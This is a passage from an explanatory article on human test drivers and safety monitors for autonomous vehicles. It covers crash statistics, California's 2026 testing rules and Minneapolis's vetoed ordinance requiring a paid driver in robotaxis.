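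The absence of deaths is even weaker evidence. Test drivers supervised roughly 5 million miles in California in the year to November 2025. At Templeton's figure of one death per 80 million miles, ordinary drivers would have had about a 6% chance of a fatal crash over that distance. Programmes also differ, as Avride's crashes show, so a good record at one company is little evidence about another.

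Templeton agrees with Koopman and Osyk on more than their conclusions suggest. Templeton also suspects a "valley of danger" in which a car is good enough to make even professionals complacent but not good enough to drive alone. They differ mainly in emphasis. Templeton stresses that road testing is unavoidable and that developers can measure and improve their crews, while Koopman and Osyk want a developer to justify its reliance on those crews in a safety case. Koopman and Osyk's position is stronger for late-stage tests, because a mature prototype makes so few dangerous faults that some may have hurt people before there are enough to measure the crew.

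### When the monitor may leave

A monitor reduces risk only while the failures they prevent outnumber the crashes they cause. The late car's monitor prevents one failure in 20 million miles. If the monitor also causes one crash in 20 million miles by taking over needlessly, the car would be just as safe without them. Even if they cause none, preventing one failure takes 800,000 hours of supervision at an average of 25 mph. Long before failures become that rare, a developer might prevent more harm by spending the money for supervision on improving the software.

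Under California's rules of April 2026, a company must test first with a test driver and then without one before it may apply to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. A company must therefore test heavy trucks for at least a million miles in total before commercial use, as Cannon (2026) explains in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

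The miles with a test driver must cover all the conditions in which the company wants to drive without one. To change the operating conditions of its driverless permit later, the company needs another 25,000 miles with a test driver, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. The monitor therefore returns when the car moves into unfamiliar conditions, where faults are most likely to become frequent again.

The mileage alone is a weak test. A light vehicle as bad as the invented middle car would make five dangerous faults on average in 50,000 miles, with less than a 1% chance of making none. But the monitor would probably catch them all, leaving a 22% chance of an unprevented failure, so the department would have to learn of the faults from the company's system-failure reports, which may leave out misjudgements by the software. A car that makes one dangerous fault per 100,000 miles would have a 61% chance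 of finishing the phase without making any.

The company must therefore also submit a description of its safety case. This must cover mechanical and electronic failures, the system's limits when it works as designed, the artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The application must also include the past year's system failures, crashes and hard-braking events. The California DMV sets no maximum number of failures in the mileage requirement, so it decides by judging the evidence, and it may consult outside experts on the safety case. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

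### Minneapolis and the paid monitor

A 2026 proposal by the Minneapolis City Council, "Workers Drive Minneapolis", would have required every robotaxi to have a licensed driver within immediate reach of the controls at all times, paid at least the minimum wage, according to *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026). KRFO reported that no other American city had such a rule. Waymo was already testing there with people behind the wheel but had not begun to carry passengers.

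The council approved the ordinance on 1 October, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On 15 October, supporters won only seven of the nine votes they needed to override the veto, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). They plan to try again. In the same week, the council of neighbouring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections.

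Robin Wonsley, a council member who supports the measure, said it was meant to protect public safety and keep immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation. A driver active in a union campaign told reporters that drivers also help drunk passengers get home and carry groceries for elderly ones. Waymo called the proposal "a de facto ban", and Frey also saw it as a back-door ban and asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety". A monitor would also make each ride more expensive to provide, by $10 if the monitor costs $20 an hour and the car completes two rides an hour.

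The safety case for such a monitor is strongest for faults that don't require a quick reaction. Hughes lists incidents in other cities in which Waymo's cars jammed roads, blocked emergency responders and passed stopped school buses. A person aboard could move a stuck car out of an ambulance's way even if their mind had been wandering for an hour. The same person would be much less reliable against a sudden swerve, and neither a minimum wage nor a seat near the controls would keep them attentive.

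If the city wants to preserve paid work, it needs the monitor however well the car drives, and it has to decide whether passengers should bear the cost. The requirement should end, if its purpose is safety, once the evidence shows that the monitor no longer prevents enough harm. California's governor faced a related choice in 2023 and vetoed a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks off the roads (Mishra, 2026). The state then spent almost three years writing rules for when these trucks may operate without a test driver.
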